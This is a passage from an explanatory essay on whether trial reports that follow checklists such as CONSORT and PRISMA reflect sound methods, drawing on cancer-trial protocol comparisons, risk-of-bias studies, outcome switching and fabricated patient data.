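The answers on blinding varied much more. Among authors whose papers didn't report whether outcome assessors were blinded, 79% said the assessors were. The figure was 50% for data analysts and only 20% for participants, although the last figure rests on about 25 papers. Authors probably mention blinding participants when they have gone to the trouble of making a convincing placebo, so a paper that doesn't mention it usually comes from a trial that didn't do it. They may leave out concealment because it seems like an administrative detail.

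The 96% for concealment and the 16% in Copenhagen are hard to reconcile, probably because the first is too high and the second too low. A protocol can omit a method that the researchers used, which would lower the Copenhagen figure. The 96% may be inflated because authors who are asked about a safeguard by letter can tell which answer makes their trial look better. They may also be remembering a trial from years earlier, or may think, like some authors who fill in checklists, that a computer-generated order is a concealed one. Devereaux and colleagues rightly conclude that readers shouldn't assume that researchers skipped a procedure they didn't report, but readers shouldn't assume that they used it either.

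### The same trials assessed twice

Vale, Tierney and Burdett (2013), in *Can trial quality be reliably assessed from published reports of cancer trials*, had access to patient data and forms on which researchers described their methods, as well as trial protocols. Their team had collected these over almost 20 years. It specialises in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials, and does them using the original data on each patient, which it gets from the researchers who ran the trials.

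They took 95 cancer trials from 13 of these meta-analyses and assessed each trial's risk of bias twice with the standard Cochrane tool, first using only the published report and then adding everything else they had. Each time, they rated each source of bias as low risk, high risk, or unclear.

| Source of bias | Low risk, from the paper alone | Low risk, with further information | Trials with the same rating both times |
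|---|---|---|---|
| How the random order was produced | 42 of 95 | 69 | 69% |
| Allocation concealment | 40 | 89 | 48% |
| Missing outcome data | 74 | 90 | 80% |
| Selective reporting of outcomes | 37 | 90 | 42% |
| Overall | 23 | 64 | 55% |

(The abstract gives the last total as 66, but the text and its percentages support 64.) To be rated at low risk overall, a trial had to be at low risk on each of the first three rows. Vale and colleagues rated every trial at low risk on blinding because the main outcome was survival, and knowing who got which treatment is unlikely to affect whether an assessor records a patient as dead.

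Assessments of allocation concealment changed only for trials whose published papers had left it unclear. There were 55 of these, and only six were still unclear after the protocols and forms were checked. The American cancer group's trials showed the same pattern.

In the row on selective reporting, the number of trials that Vale and colleagues rated at high risk fell from 48, based on the papers, to five with the extra material. They based the second rating on which outcomes were available in the patient data. If a paper left out an outcome that the data contained, the team could include it in its own meta-analysis. But the paper was still incomplete and would have misled anyone without the data. So it would be wrong to count all 43 trials that left the high-risk group as sound reports that a reviewer had misjudged.

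Reviewers who mistake poor reporting for poor methods can lose a lot of evidence. Some guidance at the time advised them to combine only trials at low risk of bias. If they had followed it using ratings based on the papers alone, five of the 13 meta-analyses would have had no trials left. Another would have kept only two of its 14 trials, with 338 of the 3,995 patients, and its result would have been inconclusive.

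Papers published after the first CONSORT statement were somewhat easier to judge. The overall rating was unclear for 83% of the trials published up to 1996 and 61% of those published later. Vale and colleagues didn't adjust for other changes over those years, so CONSORT may explain only part of the difference. Even with the extra material, the rating remained unclear for about a third of the trials, because the older protocols were often ambiguous and the older forms lacked the right questions.

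### Reporting, methods and the size of the effect

If omitting a safeguard causes bias, trials without it should tend to show larger benefits. The studies of concealment cited by Hopewell and colleagues in the CONSORT 2025 companion paper found this pattern, but they grouped trials that had unclear reports with trials that had bad methods. *Published methodological quality of randomized controlled trials does not reflect the actual* (Mhaskar, Djulbegovic and colleagues, 2012) separated the two. It covered all 429 phase III trials published up to 2006 by eight cancer groups that the National Cancer Institute sponsored.

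As in the earlier study, they found that the papers described the methods poorly, while the protocols showed methods of high quality. The sample was much larger, but the confirmation is only partly independent. Three of the five authors had also worked on the 2004 study, and the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group has the same sponsor, so the two sets of trials probably overlap.

The comparison with effect sizes was new. Mhaskar and colleagues measured the treatment's effect on survival in each trial with a hazard ratio, which is the death rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. A hazard ratio of 0.90 for a new treatment means that patients who receive it die at a rate 10% lower than those on the standard one. The team compared the hazard ratios of trials that reported a method well with those of trials that reported it poorly, and expressed the difference as a ratio. This ratio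 was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.99) for allocation concealment and 1.24 (1.05 to 1.43) for blinding.

The two ratios, 0.94 and 1.24, indicate differences in opposite directions. Suppose the well-reported trials have an average hazard ratio of 0.90, and each ratio is the poorly reported trials' average divided by the well-reported trials' average. Then 0.94 gives the poorly reported trials an average of 0.85, which makes the new treatment look better, while 1.24 gives them an average of 1.12, which makes it look worse than the standard treatment. Yet the abstract describes both as exaggerating the effect, by 6% and 24%, as does an earlier conference abstract by Mhaskar, Magazin and colleagues, *Impact of reported vs. actual methodological quality assessment on treatment effect size*.

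The researchers may have inverted the ratio for blinding, or they may have used "exaggerated" to mean any distortion. Neither abstract defines the ratio, so the direction of the blinding result is unclear, and the result isn't good evidence that trials with poorly reported blinding overstate benefits. The concealment result has a clear direction if the ratio has its usual form, but it is small, and its interval nearly reaches 1, which would mean no difference.

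When Mhaskar and colleagues judged quality by the methods described in either the protocol or the paper, effect size was not significantly associated with any aspect of quality. They conclude that studies of bias can mislead if they measure quality from reports. That seems right for this sample. If nearly all the trials concealed the allocation, a lack of concealment can't explain the slightly larger effects in trials whose papers didn't mention it. The difference could be due to chance or to anything else that distinguishes those trials, such as their age or the treatments they tested.

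Concealment and blinding may still matter. Researchers can detect the effect of a missing safeguard only if enough trials lack it, and these groups ran few such trials. The outcome was also survival, which is among the least likely to be influenced by a patient's or doctor's hopes. Patients at the migraine clinic count their own headaches, so the same lapse in blinding could bias the results far more there.

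### What the researchers planned and what they did

A protocol is evidence of what the researchers meant to do. Even if a migraine clinic's protocol requires treatment assignments to be kept in sealed envelopes, a nurse could still read an assignment by holding the envelope up to the light.

A protocol is better evidence of what happened in a trial when its plan is hard to depart from. With central randomisation, a hospital learns a patient's treatment only after registering the patient with an office elsewhere, so a protocol that requires it is fairly strong evidence that staff couldn't see the allocation list. A protocol that specifies envelopes is weaker evidence, because concealment depends much more on the people holding them. Researchers may also depart from a planned intention-to-treat analysis, because they carry it out at the end, when they know how many patients stopped treatment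 and may be tempted to leave those patients out.

Treatment can also depart from the plan, even in trials by established groups. *Does quality of radiation therapy predict outcomes of multicenter cooperative group trials* reviews 17 studies in which experts checked centrally whether hospitals had followed the protocol's instructions for radiotherapy. The share of treatment plans they judged acceptable ranged from 0 to 97% across the studies. In seven of the trials, treatment failed significantly more often in patients whose radiotherapy had been inadequate. Comparing the protocol with the paper would not have revealed the inadequate radiotherapy, since both could describe the same intended dose.

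Researchers also change their protocols while a trial is running. *Public access to protocols of contemporary cancer randomized clinical trials* (Babu, Mell and colleagues, 2021) reports that changes to eligibility, treatment and the main outcome are common, so readers need the final version to interpret the results. They need the first version too, to check whether the researchers changed the outcome after seeing the data.

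Patient data come closer to showing what happened. Vale and colleagues routinely checked the data for signs that randomisation or concealment had failed, and never had to exclude any of the 95 trials for this reason. In the migraine trial, such a check might show that the patients on the tablet had milder attacks from the start, which would reveal the nurse's steering even if the protocol and the paper both described a perfect procedure.

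### Sound trials can reveal only one kind of error

A reader who relies on reports can distrust a sound trial because its report leaves out a safeguard (a false alarm), or trust an unsound trial because its report describes a safeguard that the researchers didn't use (false reassurance). The studies of cancer groups measure false alarms well and show that they are common. Because of the choice of trials, these studies contain almost no information about false reassurance.

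The 58 papers that Soares and colleagues examined all came from trials with proper allocation concealment. They therefore provide no evidence about whether researchers who fail to conceal the allocation admit it or lie about it.

How likely a statement that allocation was concealed is to be true depends on the share of trials that conceal allocation, how often those trials report it, and how often other trials falsely claim it. The 2004 study provides only the second figure, about 40%. Suppose that trials without concealment claim it equally often. If 90 of every 100 trials in a field conceal allocation, 36 of them will report it and 4 of the other 10 will falsely claim it, so a tenth of the statements will be false. If only 50 of every 100 conceal allocation, 20 trials of each kind will report it, and half of the statements will be false. In both fields, the share of false statements equals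 the share of trials without concealment, so the statement gives the reader no additional evidence that a trial concealed allocation. If trials without concealment hardly ever claim it, the statement is strong evidence. A sample containing only trials that concealed allocation cannot show how often other trials falsely claim it.

A broader sample of trials wouldn't be enough if the protocol were the only other record. Researchers seldom write in a protocol that a nurse will keep the allocation list in her desk, because an ethics committee might object and because many bad procedures are never planned. Only one of the 102 Copenhagen protocols is known to have described inadequate concealment. Protocols are therefore much more useful for showing that a poorly reported trial had adequate methods than for showing that a well-reported trial had inadequate ones.

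A flawed trial can also have a complete and accurate report. In *Characteristics and research waste of immunotherapy randomized clinical trials*, 62 of 74 trials met the standard for adequate reporting and 37 had an avoidable design flaw, so at least 25 had both. But a study that looks for flaws by reading the papers can find only those that are evident from the papers.

Vale and colleagues' totals give a little evidence about whether published reports make bad trials look sound. From the papers alone, the team rated 40 trials at low risk on concealment, and the agreement figures imply that all 40 kept this rating once the team had seen the protocols and forms. For missing outcome data and for selective reporting, at most one trial each could have moved from low risk to high. But even with all the information, the team rated no trials at high risk on concealment, four on missing data and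 five on selective reporting. Nine high-risk ratings are far too few to estimate how often a paper makes a bad trial look sound, especially in a field where the trials, as Vale and colleagues acknowledge, "tended to be fairly well conducted".

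## Whether better-reported studies are better studies

Nearly all the cancer trials that researchers checked against protocols had sound methods, so the sample couldn't show whether well-reported trials tend to be better run than badly reported ones. That would require a sample of trials whose methods vary in quality.

In *Quality of reporting of randomized trials as a measure of methodologic quality* (2002), Huwiler-Müntener and colleagues examined 60 reports of placebo-controlled trials from 1985 to 1997. They scored each report on a 25-item scale based on the first CONSORT checklist, and separately recorded whether the trial had each of three safeguards against bias.

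| | 23 trials with low reporting scores | 18 trials with high reporting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 9 | 18 |
| Adequate allocation concealment | at most 1 | 8 (44%) |
| Adequate blinding | 16 (70%) | 16 (89%) |
| Intention-to-treat analysis | 9 (39%) | 13 (72%) |

The 18 high-scoring trials did better on all three safeguards. But Huwiler-Müntener and colleagues could judge concealment adequate in only eight of them, so at most eight had all three.

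### How far a high score moves the odds

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a trial used an intention-to-treat analysis and has only its reporting score. Of the 60 trials, 33 used one and 27 did not clearly do so, which makes the odds 33 to 27, or about 1.2 to 1. Among the high scorers the odds were 13 to 5, or 2.6 to 1. A high score therefore multiplied the odds by:

(13 ÷ 5) ÷ (33 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.1

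Trials with an intention-to-treat analysis were about 2.1 times as likely as the others to get a high score (13 of 33, against 5 of 27). The probability that a trial had such an analysis was 55% overall, 72% if it had a high score and 39% if it had a low one. With so few trials, the ratio of 2.1 is very uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 5.

The starting odds matter as much as the factor. In a field where only 20% of trials used an intention-to-treat analysis, the same factor would raise the probability that a well-reported trial used one to about 35%, so the trial would probably still lack one.

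Even 2.1 is too generous, because the 27 trials are a mixture. Fourteen used an on-treatment analysis, which excludes patients who didn't keep to their treatment, as the migraine clinic did when it dropped the 25 who stopped taking the tablet. That leaves 13 whose reports didn't make the analysis clear. Some of these may have used an intention-to-treat analysis without reporting it, which would also have lowered their reporting scores.

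According to the published figures, the 14 trials with an on-treatment analysis had a median score of 14.5. No trial in the low-scoring group scored above 10.5, so at most seven of those 14 can have been in it. The low-scoring group included 14 trials without a known intention-to-treat analysis, so in at least seven of these the problem was unclear reporting rather than a known flaw.

Among trials whose reports made the analysis clear, the median score was 15.0 for those with an intention-to-treat analysis and 14.5 for those with an on-treatment analysis, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.67). The total score is therefore almost no help in telling which analysis a trial used, and a reader would need to find where the report describes it.

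### Newer evidence from dentistry and osteopathy

Better evidence for a link comes from Elagami, Reis and colleagues (2024), in *CONSORT statement adherence and risk of bias in randomized controlled trials*. They examined 127 trials of treatments for deep tooth decay in children, published in six dental journals between 2010 and 2022. They scored each report out of 38 on a modified CONSORT scale, and the average was 21.1. They also rated each trial with RoB 2, the current version of Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, which covers five domains: randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result.

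Only one trial was at low risk of bias overall, while 75 raised "some concerns" and 51 were at high risk. The abstract mislabels the 75 as low risk. Reports of high-risk trials scored an average of 4.5 points lower on reporting than the rest, or 3.1 points lower after adjustment for characteristics such as age and registration.

Trials that scored 22 or more had 77% to 78% lower odds of being at high risk than trials that scored 17 or less. If half of the trials scoring 17 or less were at high risk, about 18% of those scoring 22 or more would be. The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could be as small as 30% or above 90%. Trials scoring 27 or more did no better than those scoring 22 to 26.

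The odds ratio of 4.5 in the dental trials isn't directly comparable with the factor of 2.1 from the 2002 study, which compares high scorers with all 60 trials. Comparing the top group with the bottom one in the 2002 study, as Elagami and colleagues did for the dental trials, gives an odds ratio of about 4 for intention-to-treat analysis. The two studies measured different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but their results don't conflict.

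*A Critical Appraisal of Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Zambonin Mazzoleni, Bergna and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in 131 trials of osteopathic treatment, in which a practitioner manipulates the patient's body by hand. Average adherence to CONSORT was 57%, ranging from 18% to 97%. In the randomisation domain, adherence was 12.3 percentage points higher with each step from high risk of bias to some concerns to low risk, a gap of about 25 points between high-risk and low-risk trials. Adherence was also lower in trials with a higher risk of bias from departures from the intended treatment, missing data or selective reporting.

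Oddly, the overall risk rating showed the opposite pattern, with lower risk associated with lower adherence. Zambonin Mazzoleni and colleagues attribute this to the way RoB 2 lets a single suspected bias determine the overall rating. The reversal may also come from their regression, which included the overall rating alongside the five domain ratings that determine it. The coefficient for the overall rating then measures only the association that remains when all five domain ratings are held fixed, so its sign means little.

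### Silence lowers both scores

In all three studies, the raters judged the methods mostly or entirely from the same report they were scoring for completeness. This can make reporting and quality appear correlated even when they are not.

Suppose 100 clinics each run a migraine trial. At 50 clinics the authors report everything, and at the other 50 they never mention allocation. In each group, 40 clinics concealed the allocation and 10 did not, so the two groups of trials are equally good. An assessor who sees only the reports will rate 40 of the well-reported trials at low risk of bias and 10 at high risk, and will rate all 50 of the badly reported trials as unclear. The share rated at low risk is then 80% among the well-reported trials and zero among the badly reported ones.

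The result also depends on how the analyst groups trials rated "unclear". If she groups them with the low-risk trials, she will find high risk in 20% of the well-reported trials and none of the others, so better reporting will appear to go with a higher risk of bias. Elagami and colleagues grouped "some concerns" with low risk. If missing information always led to "some concerns", their grouping would have worked against the association they found, which would make that association more convincing.

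But missing information can also lead to a high-risk rating. *Effectiveness of emerging technology-assisted rehabilitation in children with cerebral palsy* reviewed 46 trials and rated six as raising some concerns and seven as at high risk of bias. All the concerns were about how the trials measured outcomes, mainly because the reports did not mention or make clear whether the people assessing the children were blinded, and some of them may well have been.

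Elagami and colleagues acknowledge the overlap in their study. They could find no registration for 94 of the 127 trials, which affected both the adherence score and the risk-of-bias rating. They asked authors for missing registration numbers but not for other missing details, which they treated as deficiencies in reporting. The two trials with the best reporting scores, 36 out of 38, still raised some concerns about selective reporting. The same two people scored both adherence and risk of bias, so a bad impression of a paper on one scale could have influenced its score on the other.

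Their result probably isn't entirely circular. They report that the flaws in high-risk trials typically involved missing outcome data or how the outcome was measured, and a reader can sometimes identify such flaws from a clear report, for example one showing that a third of the children never came back. But readers can't tell how much of the association is circular without a count of how many high-risk ratings were based on information in the trial reports and how many on information missing from them.

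In *Tolerating bad health research (part 2)*, Daly, Treweek and colleagues (2025) used an older version of the Cochrane tool to reassess 140 trials from Britain, Ireland and Canada that Cochrane reviewers had already rated. They rated allocation concealment as low risk in 76 trials, unclear in 63 and high risk in one. On this evidence, the rating mostly separates trials whose reports describe concealment from those whose reports don't, and almost never identifies a trial in which somebody could see the allocation list.

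The same problem affected their ratings of selective reporting, where researchers publish only some of the outcomes they measured. Daly and colleagues lacked protocols for many of the older trials, so they generally rated a trial as low risk if the paper gave results for every outcome listed in its methods section. Under this rule they rated 105 trials as low risk, compared with 57 in the original reviews. A trial would be rated as low risk even if its researchers had deleted an unwelcome outcome from both the methods and the results.

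Scoring a trial's methods separately from its reporting doesn't solve this problem if the scorer counts an unreported method as a failure. In *The quality of reporting of RCTs*, Borg Debono, Zhang and colleagues (2012) gave 23 trials of pain relief after knee replacement a 15-point reporting score and a separate three-point score for allocation concealment, blinding and intention-to-treat analysis. A trial got a point for a method only if it used the method appropriately and reported it, so an ambiguous description earned zero, the same as a bad method.

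Disagreement between raters tends to lower the correlations instead, because random errors in either score can hide a real association. Daly and colleagues changed the original reviewers' overall rating for 49 of the 140 trials, and changed nearly half of the ratings on blinding. The published correlations could therefore be too high because of circularity or too low because of random errors, and we can't tell from their size alone which effect is larger.

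### The same overlap in systematic reviews

AMSTAR 2 (A MeaSurement Tool to Assess systematic Reviews) is a common tool for judging how well researchers carried out a systematic review. Seven of its 16 items are critical, including whether the reviewers registered a protocol, searched adequately and justified each exclusion. A review with one critical flaw is rated "low", and a review with more than one is rated "critically low". A review with no critical flaws is rated "high" if it has at most one lesser flaw and "moderate" if it has more.

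*Reporting and methodological quality of systematic reviews underpinning clinical practice guidelines* (Khan, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applied PRISMA and AMSTAR 2 to 90 reviews cited in eight clinical guidelines on low back pain. Average PRISMA adherence was 83%, far above the figures for the trials. But only 22 reviews were rated high on AMSTAR 2, while 54 were rated moderate, 10 low and 4 critically low. Thirty-five reviews satisfied at least 90% of the PRISMA items, so at least 13 of them were not rated high for methods.

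Even 22 may be too many, because adherence was only 46% on the item about justifying exclusions and 47% on the item about publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Both items are critical, so applying the rule strictly would probably have put far more than 14 reviews in the bottom two categories. Khan and colleagues gave half credit for partly satisfied items and may not have counted those as critical flaws.

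Reviews with higher AMSTAR 2 ratings also had higher PRISMA scores. Some of this association arises because the two lists overlap and the raters judged both from the published review. For example, the sentence "Two reviewers screened each record independently" earns credit for reporting on PRISMA and for good conduct on AMSTAR 2, although the rater can't verify that it is true. However, if a review lists its excluded studies with reasons, a reader can look up the studies and judge whether the reasons hold.

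### Registration, statisticians and journals

Good reporting and sound methods may also occur together because something else improves both. Suppose one migraine clinic works with a trials unit, whose specialists help design and run trials. The unit assigns patients to treatments centrally and later gives the clinic a template for the paper. Another clinic has no such help, keeps its list of treatment assignments in the nurse's desk, and writes a vague report. Across many such clinics, adherence would correlate with quality even though neither causes the other.

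A reader who has only the paper could use adherence to a reporting checklist as a clue that a competent team ran the trial. But if a journal makes a clinic without a trials unit complete a checklist after a badly run trial, the paper will be fuller without the trial being any better. The clue would also become less useful as more journals did this, because clinics with and without expert help would produce similar-looking reports.

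Tsuge, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Association of Use of GRADE, Protocol Registration, and Journal Impact Factor*, looked for factors linked to both reporting and methodological quality in 219 reviews from rehabilitation journals. After adjustment for other characteristics, reviews that used GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence, satisfied 4.3 more PRISMA items and 2.5 more AMSTAR 2 items than those that did not. Registered reviews satisfied 3.4 more PRISMA items and 2.1 more AMSTAR 2 items than unregistered ones.

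Part of this is also circular, because PRISMA has items on both certainty and registration, and AMSTAR 2 has one on the protocol. But AMSTAR 2 has no item on GRADE, so the 2.5-item difference suggests that teams who rate certainty are more careful in other ways too.

A statement that the authors had used PRISMA 2020 was associated with meeting 0.45 more PRISMA items and 0.07 fewer AMSTAR 2 items, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the dental trials, a statement that the authors had followed CONSORT did not predict the risk of bias, although only 19 trials included one.

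Registration is probably the best-supported of the common factors. Registered dental trials scored more than five points higher on reporting after adjustment, and adherence was 19 percentage points higher in osteopathic trials with a registered protocol. According to Cochrane's *Spotlight On AEMG*, a 2025 summary of work by its adverse effects group, trials registered before they began had a lower risk of bias. But registration also gives assessors something to compare with the paper, so it can improve a rating by removing doubt, even if the researchers ran the trial no differently.

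The evidence on journals is mixed. Tsuge and colleagues found that reviews did slightly better on both lists when they appeared in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. *Quality Assessment of Systematic Reviews on Gluteal Augmentation* reports no correlation between impact factor and AMSTAR 2 scores. In the 23 knee-replacement trials, neither the reporting score nor the methods score was significantly associated with impact factor, sample size, declared funding or the journal's adoption of CONSORT. However, a sample this small could easily miss a real association.

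Daly and colleagues give risk ratings for the 45 trials in which they could identify a statistician. Subtracting these from their totals gives the ratings for the other 95.

| Overall risk of bias | Statistician identified (45 trials) | No statistician identified (95 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 (27%) | 10 (11%) |
| Unclear | 5 (11%) | 36 (38%) |
| High | 28 (62%) | 49 (52%) |

Trials with a statistician were more often rated at low risk of bias, but also more often at high risk. The clearest difference is that fewer of them were rated unclear, perhaps because statisticians help authors write reports that are clear enough to judge. Of the 20 trials with support from a trials unit or similar centre, 40% were at low risk, compared with 12% of the other 120.

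Daly and colleagues consider these results inconclusive because the numbers are small and many papers did not report who was involved. Circularity affects even this comparison, because a team that forgets to mention its statistician may also forget to mention how it concealed the allocation.

### Looking for a judgement that doesn't depend on the report

Newer methods for assessing bias try to separate what happened in a trial from how the researchers described it. Under the manual for ROBUST-RCT, a tool from McMaster University (2025), assessors first decide whether the researchers implemented a safeguard, but assessors who have only the paper must still guess if it leaves this information out.

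Reviewers can judge a study better when they have more than the published report. Researchers at the NHMRC Clinical Trials Centre (2025) in Sydney describe how to use each participant's original data to assess risk of bias. These data allow checks that are impossible from the report alone, and can reduce uncertainty and sometimes lower the assessed risk. Vale and colleagues' reassessment of cancer trials had already shown that this change can be large. *The quality of reporting might not reflect the quality* recommends a simpler step, asking the researchers who ran the study. Its writers had noticed that different reviews gave the same trials different quality ratings.

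A proper test of the link between adherence and quality would need two teams. One would score adherence from the papers, while the other judged the methods from protocols, logs and participant data without seeing those scores. The sample would also need plenty of badly run trials. None of the studies of adherence and quality described here meets all these conditions.

Researchers can also skip judging the methods and test whether trials that lack some mark of quality produce different results. *Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect in meta-analyses* (2002) tested 24 such marks in 276 trials from four areas of medicine. Across the whole sample, none was significantly associated with the size of the treatment effect. Seven associations were significant within single areas, but they were not all in the same direction. Mhaskar and colleagues likewise found no significant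 association in cancer trials once they judged the methods from protocols as well as papers.

A more recent survey of such research, which Daly and colleagues cite, did find moderate-certainty evidence that trials with inadequate random sequences or allocation concealment overestimate treatment effects. It also found high-certainty evidence that assessors who know which treatment participants received overestimate effects on subjective outcomes, but the effect of this knowledge on other outcomes was uncertain.

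## How a report can satisfy every item and still mislead

In some samples, trials with fuller reports also have better methods. A reader can't rely on this when judging a single report, because a report can cover every item on its checklist and still mislead her about the treatment. This can happen in at least four ways, and each takes a different check to find. The table gives an example of each from the migraine clinic. In the last row, the example is a paper the clinic writes from a public health survey.

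| What the clinic reports | What is wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody was blinded | Patients who know their treatment count their own migraines | Judging whether the method suits the outcome |
| The main outcome was headache severity | The protocol named migraine days, which did not improve | Comparing the report with the protocol |
| Results for all 200 patients | Staff made 60 of the patients by copying others | Inspecting the data on each patient |
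| People with migraine eat less zinc | Staff tried dozens of nutrients and had no reason to suspect zinc | Asking why they chose this question |

### An honest report of a weak design

Authors can satisfy item 20a of the CONSORT (2025) checklist by reporting that nobody was blinded, and many authors in the Nature journals reported this once the journals required a statement on blinding. Item 20b covers how the researchers achieved blinding, but it begins "If blinded", so an unblinded trial has one fewer item to satisfy than a blinded one.

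A lack of blinding matters most when patients judge the outcome themselves, as in the migraine trial. The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome is a disputed example. According to *The Draft Report by the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Healthcare*, a critique of the evidence for those treatments, the trial had 641 participants, no blinding and two subjective main outcomes, fatigue and physical functioning. The lack of blinding wasn't careless, because one of the treatments was cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, and patients know when they are having it. But the researchers also chose outcomes that a patient's hopes could influence, and reporting both facts clearly doesn't make the result more believable.

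To catch this kind of weakness, a reader has to ask whether the method was good enough for the outcome. This requires only the report and some knowledge of trials, though competent readers can still disagree, as they have about the PACE trial.

The critique also objects to changes in the trial's scoring. The researchers lowered the recovery threshold for physical functioning from 85 to 60, and raised the highest score at which patients could enter the trial from 60 to 65. A patient who scored 60 or 65 could then enter the trial while already meeting the threshold for recovery. An alert reader could notice this overlap from the final thresholds, but would need to see the earlier ones to learn that the researchers had changed them.

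### Outcomes that changed without notice

Changing the outcomes during a trial gives luck more chances. Suppose the migraine tablet does nothing and the clinic tests it on 13 independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold. The probability that at least one looks significant is:

1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49

Real outcomes overlap, so the true figure would be lower, and some of the chance results would count against the tablet. But if the clinic promotes a favourable outcome after seeing the results and drops the others, readers will see a success without knowing how many outcomes the clinic measured.

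In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) looked for such changes in every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The 67 trials averaged between 13 and 14 planned outcomes each. The team compared each paper with its pre-trial protocol or, if none was public, with its registry entry. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper's authors declared the change, because CONSORT allows declared changes. They sent the journal a correction letter for every trial with an undeclared discrepancy.

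| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |

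The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new. Thirteen trials left out at least one planned primary outcome.

The team wrote letters about 58 trials (87%). A single undeclared secondary outcome was enough for a letter, and the team deliberately didn't judge whether the changes affected the findings, so 87% isn't the share of trials with wrong conclusions. They cite an earlier review that found eight studies of whether switching outcomes had changed the statistical significance of the published results. In those studies, switching favoured significant results in half of the trials.

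Strictly speaking, these papers broke CONSORT, which requires authors to declare such changes, but a rater who has only the paper can't tell. The paper passes the item on outcomes because it lists them, and the item on changes seems not to apply because none are mentioned. All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsers.

The journals' replies help to explain why the problem persists. Editors at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship", since planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones. CONSORT allows for this, because it asks authors only to disclose the change. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they lacked space for every planned outcome, although their papers reported several new ones. *JAMA* also considered inaccurate registry entries a matter for the people who run the registries. Entries can indeed be inaccurate. For one *Annals* trial,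 the team found three different sets of outcomes in two registries and a protocol from the same period.

The *New England Journal* replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". But it had the best record on primary outcomes, so whether a journal was listed as an endorser was a poor guide to what its papers contained. The editors also said that any interested reader could compare the documents. Goldacre and colleagues took between one and seven hours per trial to do this, and the editors made a mistake in one comparison, confusing the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

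### Invented patients

Comparing a paper with its protocol won't expose researchers who invent data to fit the plan, so someone has to look at the data. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020), an editor of that journal, assessed 526 randomised trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them he had individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each participant. For the rest he had the manuscript and whatever else he could find, such as protocols and the authors' earlier papers.

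| | With individual patient data (153 trials) | Without (373 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| False data found | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Judged a "zombie" | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its falsehoods were so serious that a journal would retract it if they were discovered after publication.

The two groups of trials differed from the start. At first, Carlisle requested spreadsheets only for trials that looked suspicious. From March 2019, the journal requested them routinely, but mainly from authors in the countries that submitted the most trials, including China, India and Egypt. So 44% is not an estimate for all trials, although *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* cites it as the share of all trials submitted to the journal.

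The early suspicions explain little of the 44%. When the 16 trials with spreadsheets from before the policy change are excluded, 59 of the other 137 (43%) had false data. The choice of countries may explain more. The share of all submissions in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% before the change to 29% after it. Authors are unlikely to have become so much more dishonest that spring, so he had probably been missing most of the false data until then.

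Some false data could be detected without a spreadsheet. One manuscript gave 32 rates, such as 26 patients out of 100 and 66 out of 100, and every number of patients was even. If odd and even numbers are equally likely and the rates are independent, this would happen by chance about once in four billion times. But most false data looked unremarkable in summary. A typical paper gave averages for five characteristics of the patients at the start, while a typical spreadsheet had more than 4,500 cells. In one spreadsheet of 536 rows, Carlisle found copied blocks only after sorting the patients by age, height and weight. By then he had edited the paper through five revisions and the journal had published it. In another case, the authors said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

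Carlisle made these judgements himself, knowing who the authors were, and he acknowledges that he may have been more likely to distrust submissions from some countries. His label "false" also covers honest mistakes. The journal published two of the trials after the authors corrected what seemed to be minor errors.

Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 submissions from the last year of the same period. They counted 35 zombie trials, which they call "problematic". Using Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, they rated 34% of the problematic trials at high risk, compared with 44% of the trials with less serious integrity problems. They rated two problematic trials at low risk. These results make sense because the tool assesses methods, which can be made up along with the patients.

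Neither study scored adherence to CONSORT, so we don't know how complete these reports were. But someone who fabricates a trial can write a suitable sentence for every item, because no item covers whether the patients existed.

Journals can usually get the data if they ask. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that authors sent individual patient data for 59 of 68 trials (87%) when *Anaesthesia* requested it, although only 14 of the manuscripts had offered any. For six trials, authors then found errors in their own manuscripts without further prompting. Inspecting the data can still miss fabrication. Carlisle sometimes found false data only on a second or third look, and a forger who generated plausible random numbers instead of copying and pasting might well escape detection.

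### Real data and an empty question

Other papers mislead although the data are real and the calculations may be correct. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines a new sample of Americans every two years. Anyone can download the results, which cover over 700 variables in the latest round, and test whether one variable is associated with another. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that each linked a single predictor from the survey to a health condition. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, compared with 190 in 2024 by early October. The team suspects that AI tools and paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers, account for part of the rise.

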